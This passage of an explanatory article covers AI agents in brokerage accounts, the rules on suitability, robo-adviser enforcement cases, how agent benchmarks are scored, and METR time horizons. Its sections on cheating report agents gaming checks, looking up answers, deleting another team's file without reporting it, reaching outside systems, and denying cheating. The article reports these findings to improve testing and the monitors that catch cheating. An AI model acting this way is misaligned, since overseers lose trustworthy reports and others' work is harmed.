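Charles Schwab has been much stricter. In October, Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026) reported that the firm was blocking agents that tried to log in on clients' behalf. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes dozens of attempts a week and a similar ban at JPMorgan Chase. Schwab is testing an official connection for one AI model, but EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that the model cannot move client funds. Schwab's own assistant, Charley, will start with information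 and administrative tasks and will not trade.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, also suggested in December that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log their activity in detail and give someone clear authority to shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA seems to have had the firms' own agents in mind. If brokers applied the same advice to customers' agents, they would have to withdraw most of these products.

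### Who has to make sure the advice fits?

Suitability is the legal requirement that investment advice fit the client's goals, circumstances, and ability and willingness to bear risk. Ability and willingness can differ, since someone saving for a house deposit next year may be relaxed about losses but unable to afford them.

In the United States, a registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to advise with care and put the client's interests ahead of its own. This duty also applies to robo-advisers, which "have the same obligations as all investment advisers", according to an SEC official quoted by CFO Dive. Brokers must act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but not when they only carry out the customer's order, because that isn't a recommendation.

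The main EU law on investment services, MiFID II, requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including ability to bear losses), and goals (including risk tolerance). The firm must then recommend only what is suitable. EU law also requires firms to act honestly, fairly and in the client's best interests, though it does not generally call this a fiduciary duty. Separate data-protection rules limit how firms can use personal data to profile clients automatically.

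These duties partly explain why short questionnaires became standard. Gamba and colleagues point out that fixed questions and answers leave records that a supervisor can audit, test against past data and compare with the firm's stated process. If 14 points should lead to a 60% stock portfolio, an auditor can search for clients with 14 points and a different portfolio. A free conversation might reveal a client's worry about her job, but it would be much harder to check, particularly if the same model might respond differently next time.

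An auditable process can still give poor advice. An auditor can use the records to check whether the firm applied its cut-offs consistently, but the cut-offs may be wrong. Explanations may not help clients notice this. Gamba and colleagues cite research finding that the explanations firms gave to meet European transparency rules sometimes increased clients' trust without improving their understanding.

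It's less clear who is responsible for suitability when a customer's AI agent picks the trades. According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that an agent's suggestion is like one from the internet or a friend. The company also says it does not guarantee the suitability of what agents produce, and that customers bear the risk of their trades. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC in June how it viewed brokerage and advice through AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. The SEC had earlier proposed applying conflict-of-interest rules directly to algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry objected.

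### How rule-based services failed

Robo-advisers were failing clients years before brokers connected language models to accounts. In December 2018, the SEC announced its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, including one over Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting. Wealthfront and Betterment both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts with the firm to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale. The SEC found that nobody had programmed the software to do this (*In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC*, 2018). Wash sales could occur when the service rebalanced a portfolio or a client requested a trade, and they occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in the programme.

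The financial effect was smaller than you might expect from that percentage. Wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses that Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016, and they generally postpone a tax benefit rather than eliminate it. The firm paid a $250,000 penalty. The SEC mainly objected that Wealthfront had promised to check for wash sales but had no such check, and that it lacked an adequate procedure for comparing its promises with what the software did.

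A robo-adviser can also carry out its instructions correctly and still breach its duties. The SEC (2021) charged SoFi Wealth with breaching its fiduciary duty by favoring its own products when it moved assets in about 20,000 accounts from other companies' funds into two new funds from its parent company.

Betterment's case involved three separate problems, which overlapped in time. The averages in the last column follow from the SEC's totals.

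| Problem | What clients expected | What the software did | Clients or accounts that lost out | Tax benefits lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent scans, 2016–2019 | A scan every trading day | Scanned each account every other trading day | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits, 2017–2019 | Normal harvesting with two portfolio strategies | Skipped some types of asset where the two strategies' funds overlapped | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
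| Two coding errors, 2015–2019 | Harvesting after they switched it on | Left it switched off | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,600 |

Betterment reduced the scans because of limits on its overall trading volume. It did not analyse how this would affect clients, and some of its marketing continued to mention daily scans for more than three years. The limits on clients with two strategies had the sensible purpose of preventing the kind of tax problem that Wealthfront had missed, but Betterment didn't tell clients that combining strategies could reduce their harvesting.

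In all, clients lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts, and Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty. The SEC also found that Betterment breached its fiduciary duty by changing its client contract without notice. One change, in July 2018, added a disclaimer that the firm did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses.

The coding errors affected the fewest accounts but did the most damage to each. In one, two databases failed to work together properly, which disabled harvesting for at least 150 accounts. The other disabled it for more than 600 joint trust accounts. Both lasted more than two and a half years, and Betterment learned of them only when a client and an outside adviser asked questions. An account with no harvests looks the same whether it had no losses to harvest or the software never checked, so a test that examined only completed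 trades would have missed both errors.

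## How do testers decide whether an agent has completed its task?

Most testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. Scoring needs care because a failed run can look like a successful one, as Betterment's unnoticed coding errors showed. A scorer therefore needs to know both what the agent did and what it should have done.

### What a benchmark contains

Testing an agent requires an environment for it to act in, whereas a chatbot benchmark can be little more than a list of questions and answers. Testers build a copy of the systems the agent would use at work, such as a shop's database or an office's shared files, and reset it before every run. They give the agent tools for reading and changing the copy. Each task starts with a written request, and a scorer decides afterwards whether the run succeeded.

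*What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the APEX-Agents benchmark. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its tasks. The agent gets a prompt and a set of files and applications, many of them irrelevant, so it must also find the ones it needs.

Some benchmarks add a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too. This is closer to technical support, where the agent may have to talk someone through changing a setting on their phone. Simulated users are cheap and patient, but *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports the criticism that they may be more predictable than real ones.

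### The lamp order as a scored task

The case of the customer who ordered the same lamp twice would make a reasonable τ-bench task. The version below is invented, but the scoring follows τ-bench's method.

The tester first writes private instructions for the simulated customer. In them, the customer has ordered a lamp twice by mistake, wants to cancel the second order, and wants to know how much money they will get back. The customer has also ordered a third lamp as a present for their sister and wants to keep it. The agent sees only the shop's policy, its tools and what the customer tells it.

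The tester also stores the expected result, which here is one change to the database (the second order is cancelled, with "ordered by mistake" as the reason) and one number that the agent must give the customer, 40. In this example, the shop's software refunds cancelled orders automatically.

After the conversation ends, the scorer takes a fresh copy of the database, makes the expected change, and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. It then searches the agent's messages for "40". Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

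$$r = r_{\text{database}} \times r_{\text{message}}$$

| What the agent does | Database check | Message check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the details, cancels the second order and mentions the $40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancels the second order but never mentions the amount | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels the sister's order and mentions the $40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Promises the $40 but cancels nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
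| Cancels the second order without asking for confirmation, then mentions the $40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the scorer detects the mix-up that the shop's tools missed, because the tester wrote down which order the customer meant. In the last row, the scoring fails because the database doesn't show that the agent skipped the required confirmation. The message check is also crude, since a plain text search for "40" would accept "$400".

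The simulated customer can also cause errors. If the model playing the customer fails to follow its instructions and agrees to cancel the sister's order, the agent scores zero for doing what the customer asked.

### What other scoring methods miss

Comparing databases works only when a task has one acceptable final state, as "Sell $4,000 of the stock fund" does. For tasks with many acceptable final states, such as "put my spare cash somewhere sensible", testers have three common alternatives.

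The simplest method is to ask a question with a short, exact answer. GAIA, a benchmark that Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, has 466 such questions. One asks for the enrolment figure that a US government website lists for a particular clinical trial on acne patients, and the answer is 90. An agent may need to search, open several pages and read a table to find it, but scoring only requires comparing the final answer with the stored one, after allowing for differences in formatting. This test is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it. However, a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent read the table, guessed, or found a copy of the benchmark's answers online. Nor does it show whether the agent did any damage along the way, which matters little for web research but a great deal for an agent with access to a brokerage account.

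A language model can judge work that has no single right answer, such as a letter to a client. The tester gives the model criteria and asks it to rate one piece of work or choose the better of two. The judge can read the whole trajectory, so it could notice the missing confirmation in the lamp task. El Filali and Bedar warn that the judge's biases and failures carry over into the results. If the judge and the agent run on the same model, they may well share a misunderstanding, and then the judge would approve the mistake.

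Experts can grade the work by hand. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The main score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The highest score was 2.5% at launch and 16.1% eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

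Hand grading comes closest to how an employer would judge the work, but it is slow and expensive. El Filali and Bedar consider it unsuitable for continuous testing and note that developers mostly use expert judgements to check cheaper methods. Many benchmarks therefore mix methods, using code to check what it can and people or models for the rest.

### A benchmark for wealth management

In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, Milsom (2025) built a test based on the work of a financial adviser's assistant. Typical tasks include calculating a client's net worth, checking portfolio weights against the records, and preparing year-end summaries.

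The test extends TheAgentCompany, an earlier benchmark of 175 office tasks set in a simulated small software firm. Milsom kept its shared documents, chat system, project tracker and simulated colleagues, and added a client database and fictional financial data. The agent can browse, run code and message the colleagues, who are played by a language model.

Code grades each task against several checkpoints. For a net-worth report, these might check that the file is in the right folder and has the right columns, that the figures match the grader's own calculation, and that the agent sent a message in the required format. Milsom counts a task as resolved only if every checkpoint passes. The graders are strict about columns and file locations but accept harmless differences in number formatting. An exact file comparison could fail a correct report for writing "12,500.00" instead of "12500".

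Partial credit can be misleading. Suppose one agent calculates the client's net worth correctly but saves the report in the wrong folder. A simple grader finds no file, so the first three checks fail and the agent gets 25%. A second agent saves a neat report with the wrong net worth in the right folder and gets 75%. An employee could fix the first mistake in a minute, but the second could reach the client. All-or-nothing scoring fails both agents, which is probably better here, though it doesn't show how close the first agent came. In TheAgentCompany's original test, the best of seven models (all now old) completed 24% of tasks and scored about 34% with partial credit.

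Milsom wrote each of the 12 tasks in two versions. A "high-autonomy" brief states the goal and leaves more for the agent to work out, while a "low-autonomy" brief specifies details such as file paths and columns. Autonomy here means how much the instructions leave open, not whether anyone approves the agent's actions. The agent generally passed more checkpoints and completed more tasks with the detailed briefs, while cost and number of steps changed only modestly. It struggled mainly with finding files, using the right locations and delivering the result, rather than with the arithmetic.

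That finding may mean that the agent was bad at working out what an office needs, or that the short briefs left out details nobody could have inferred. El Filali and Bedar point out that if the grader expects a file in a folder that the brief never mentions, the score partly measures guesswork.

The benchmark also has few clients, tidy invented data and a closed set of systems, and Milsom tested mainly one agent configuration. Milsom chose assistant work because code can check it objectively, so the benchmark covers the paperwork around investment advice but not whether the advice is suitable for the client.

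### Errors in the benchmark itself

Stored answers can be wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron et al., 2025) found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks and released a corrected version. Not every fault makes a task impossible, but an agent that handles a faulty request properly can get a zero, while one that repeats the tester's mistake gets full marks. As agents improve, these faults account for a larger share of their failures. An agent that fails 60% of the tasks probably has real weaknesses, but when an agent fails only 10%, nearly all of those failures may be due to errors in the benchmark.

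A scorer can also give credit to an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that takes no action and returns empty replies scored 38% on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. That is slightly above the roughly 35% that Yao and colleagues originally reported for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

The do-nothing agent succeeds because some customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. The agent should refuse these requests, but refusing and not responding both leave the database unchanged, so both pass the database check. Many of these tasks also don't require the agent to give the customer any particular information.

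A robo-adviser test could easily have the same flaw. If the portfolios in 40 of 100 test accounts were already close to their targets, a program that made no trades would score 40%. Testers can detect this problem by running a do-nothing agent before any real one. They can then require evidence that the agent reached the right decision, such as a clear refusal or a record that it checked the account.

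Benchmarks other than τ-bench have such problems too. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on four more benchmarks, rating one as verified and three as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on another four.

### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent can also exploit a flaw in the check to pass without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. Suppose a tester asks an agent to bring a portfolio of 64% stocks back to its 60% target, and the scorer checks that the holdings match the target. If the agent has permission to edit the settings, it can change the target to 64% and pass without placing a trade.

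The most common shortcut on tests with secret answers is looking up the answer. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the real situation. For instance, an agent repairing old software might find the fix that the original programmers later published.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much cheating can distort results. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, each with a hidden string of text that the agent had to find. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but they solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions and by reading the answer from the testing system's files.

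Kouremetis then added instructions not to cheat. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, so a tester who only blocked the web would have missed it.

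Agents can also copy each other's shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

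### How testers look for cheating

Asking an agent whether it has completed its task is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated. When researchers asked afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

AISI therefore uses a language model to read whole trajectories and flag any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheats people had already identified. They treat its counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to a July 2026 report on the Chinese news site ifeng. AISI also checks results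 by hand before publishing capability scores, to make sure cheating hasn't affected them.

In one of AISI's cases, the testers had set up the environment wrongly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage.

In a newer method, testers deliberately tempt the agent with shortcuts whose use they can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added such shortcuts to a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks. For example, a tester might leave an answer file in a forbidden folder and record whether the agent uses it. No person or model has to interpret the trajectory, but the method can only detect the use of shortcuts that the tester planted.

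In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its test has 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counted a run as cheating if the agent tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

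| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The order near the top is much less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be easier to manage if the tester could identify the scenario.

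These rates aren't comparable with the others because Gray Swan counts harmful shortcuts in everyday work, AISI counts attempts in cybersecurity tests, and Kouremetis's gap between passing and solving covers only cheats that worked. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

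### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by having people grade AI's work on tasks that its staff do regularly. The project grew out of researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his job in February 2026, when the AI failed every task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks included coding, data analysis, designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders scored each task against a list of requirements that they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

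The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the work was done, since the models may have met the easier requirements. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automated scorer that checked only for a finished experiment and a written conclusion could have passed this work.

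Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Dropping it makes sense if the aim is to find out what remains difficult, but it lowers the average score. The scores therefore reflect only the tasks that Epoch still needed people for.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with six models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

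The gap exists partly because an index combines different abilities into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the scores of the two models' predecessors. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A user who chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

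The type of task probably matters more. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks. Epoch's tasks also require judgement, such as choosing which result to emphasise or what to leave out of a crowded chart. Two models could be equally good at questions with checkable answers but differ considerably in judgement.

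The exact size of the gap is uncertain. With October's 11 equally weighted tasks, a single task could move a model's average by up to nine points. The graders also applied one organisation's standards, and another employer might care less about a cluttered chart. But replacing the graders with a model would have been risky, because Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

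## How does an agent's chance of success change as the task gets longer?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. In the simplest model, a task has $n$ stages, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, the stages are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each stage right 99% of the time completes 90% of 10-stage tasks, 61% of 50-stage tasks and 37% of 100-stage tasks. To complete 90% of 100-stage tasks, it would have to get each stage right about 99.9% of the time.

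### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula assumes that every error is final, but agents repair some of their errors, such as the mistyped card identifier in the lamp example. If an agent repairs four out of five errors, an error rate of 1% per stage effectively falls to 0.2%, and the chance of success on 100 stages rises from 37% to 82%. An agent can repair only the errors it can notice, which excludes the one that affected the sister's lamp.

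Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent misreads the records of one client in a hundred, gets every stage wrong for that client, and makes no other mistakes. Its average success rate is still 99% per stage, but it completes 99% of 100-stage tasks, compared with about 37% if errors were independent.

Some stages matter more than others. Ordering the wrong fund is a much bigger problem than writing an awkward sentence in a message to the client. If only 10 of the 100 stages can ruin the task, an agent that gets each stage right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of success.

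All of this makes the formula's estimate of the chance of success too low, but the estimate can also be too high. In a long run, the scaffold may shorten the history and lose a detail that later stages need, so $p$ can fall as the run goes on. Researchers have to test agents on tasks of different lengths to find out which effect is larger.

### How METR measures length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Counting stages isn't practical when agents choose their own steps, because one agent may take 20 actions on a task and another 200. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time.

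The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, generally giving them the same instructions as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. For the 29% of tasks with no usable human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

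The agent attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. METR checks suspicious runs for reward hacking, records each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is a logistic curve, shaped like an S. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from 10 hours to 20. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%:

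$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work by itself. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced, illustrates how these figures relate. METR (2026), a March analysis of METR's own modelling choices, gives figures corrected for a term in the fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

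After the correction, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. These horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. An employer who can tolerate failure on one task in five could therefore give the agent tasks only about a tenth as long as an employer who can tolerate failure on half of them.

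The precision of "11 hours 59 minutes" is misleading, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

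### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simpler curve for the same kind of data. In this model, the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. It is the $p^n$ model again, with minutes instead of stages, and it works like radioactive decay:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

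The model has only one adjustable number, so in the model the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. For Opus 4.6, that would be almost four hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%.

The table compares the two curves for Opus 4.6, using METR's corrected figures.

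| Length of task for a human expert | Success on METR's curve | Success on the half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

In the METR data that Ord analysed, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 0.25 is close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. Later models fit less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18 (before METR's correction). The ratio for Opus 4.6 is 0.10.

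Part of this mismatch comes from how METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the human completion times also shorten the 80% horizon.

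Even so, the ratio stays well below 0.32 after these adjustments. It is a little over 0.2 with the altered data, about 0.19 if all models must share the same slope, and about 0.17 after an approximate correction for errors in the human times. So agents probably do fail more often than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now accepts another researcher's finding that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, for every model tested. The new curve for success against task length has an extra parameter, $k$, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it declines. For AI agents, $k$ clusters around 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. For people doing the same tasks, $k$ is about 0.37. If an agent and a group of people had the same 50% horizon, the people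 would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

### Tasks an agent always solves

Ord pointed out that mixing easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant within each task. A falling rate is therefore not enough to show that agents improve as they work through a task.

Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of completing each stage in half of its tasks and a 97% chance in the other half. It would complete 86% of tasks with 10 stages and 48% of tasks with 100 stages. If all the tasks were equally hard, the 86% rate would imply only 23% at 100 stages. The actual rate is higher because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks. Most of the runs still on track in the later stages are easy tasks, so the average success rate per stage rises even though the agent hasn't improved.

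METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks and had mixed results on about 97%.

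Running the agent again after a failure won't help much with the third of tasks that GPT-5 always fails, though it would often help if the agent had an even chance of success on every task. A firm that could identify the tasks the agent always passes could assign it only those. An investment agent with a 50% success rate might handle every ordinary account correctly but fail whenever a recent sale makes the wash-sale rule relevant, and the success rate alone wouldn't show this.

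The time a task takes a human is a rough guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Extending an agent's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

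### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

Many tasks need far better than 80% reliability. An adviser would not keep an agent that sent one order in five to the wrong account, and probably not one that did so once in a hundred orders. However, estimates of the 99% horizon depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, METR's logistic curve gives about 19 seconds and the half-life curve about ten minutes. In another comparison, Ord shows that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 at 99%, and he calls these horizons ["deeply uncertain"](Ord).

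Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require a much bigger test. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human completion times harder to measure.

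Even the 80% horizon is disputed. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are about ten times too long because they ignore how much difficulty varies between tasks of equal length. METR found that using other reasonable curves mostly lengthens the 80% horizon, at most doubling it. A firm that needs to know whether an agent will complete certain tasks four times out of five should test it on those tasks.

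### Measurement at the end of 2026

By spring 2026, the best agents were passing most of METR's long tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

The suite has too few long tasks to show where such an agent's success falls to 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true value, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take from four to 64 hours.

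The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, they still double at the same rate.

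On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

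That is presumably a 50% horizon, and it isn't directly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 because the tasks have changed. When METR last changed its suite, in January, its estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose by 55%.

Calibrating longer tasks takes many hours of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt a task, so a single 40-hour task could take 160 hours. Open-ended tasks are difficult to evaluate because no program can decide whether the agent succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

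### From software tests to other work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. The human times come from people who know little about the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours for a new employee than for someone who knows the code.

Horizons in other fields can be very different. METR reports that they are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. An investment agent that reads account data through a broker's software might therefore do much better than one that clicks through the broker's website, though neither agent's horizon would measure whether its advice suited the client.

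Even within AI research, results on real work look worse than those in the chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. If these tasks were like the ones used for the chart, an agent with a 50% horizon of a working week should complete much more than 46% of those that take a few hours.

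*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between 80% horizons at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. I would treat those factors as rough, because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a different index of benchmark scores, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible.

The direction is still believable because METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it.

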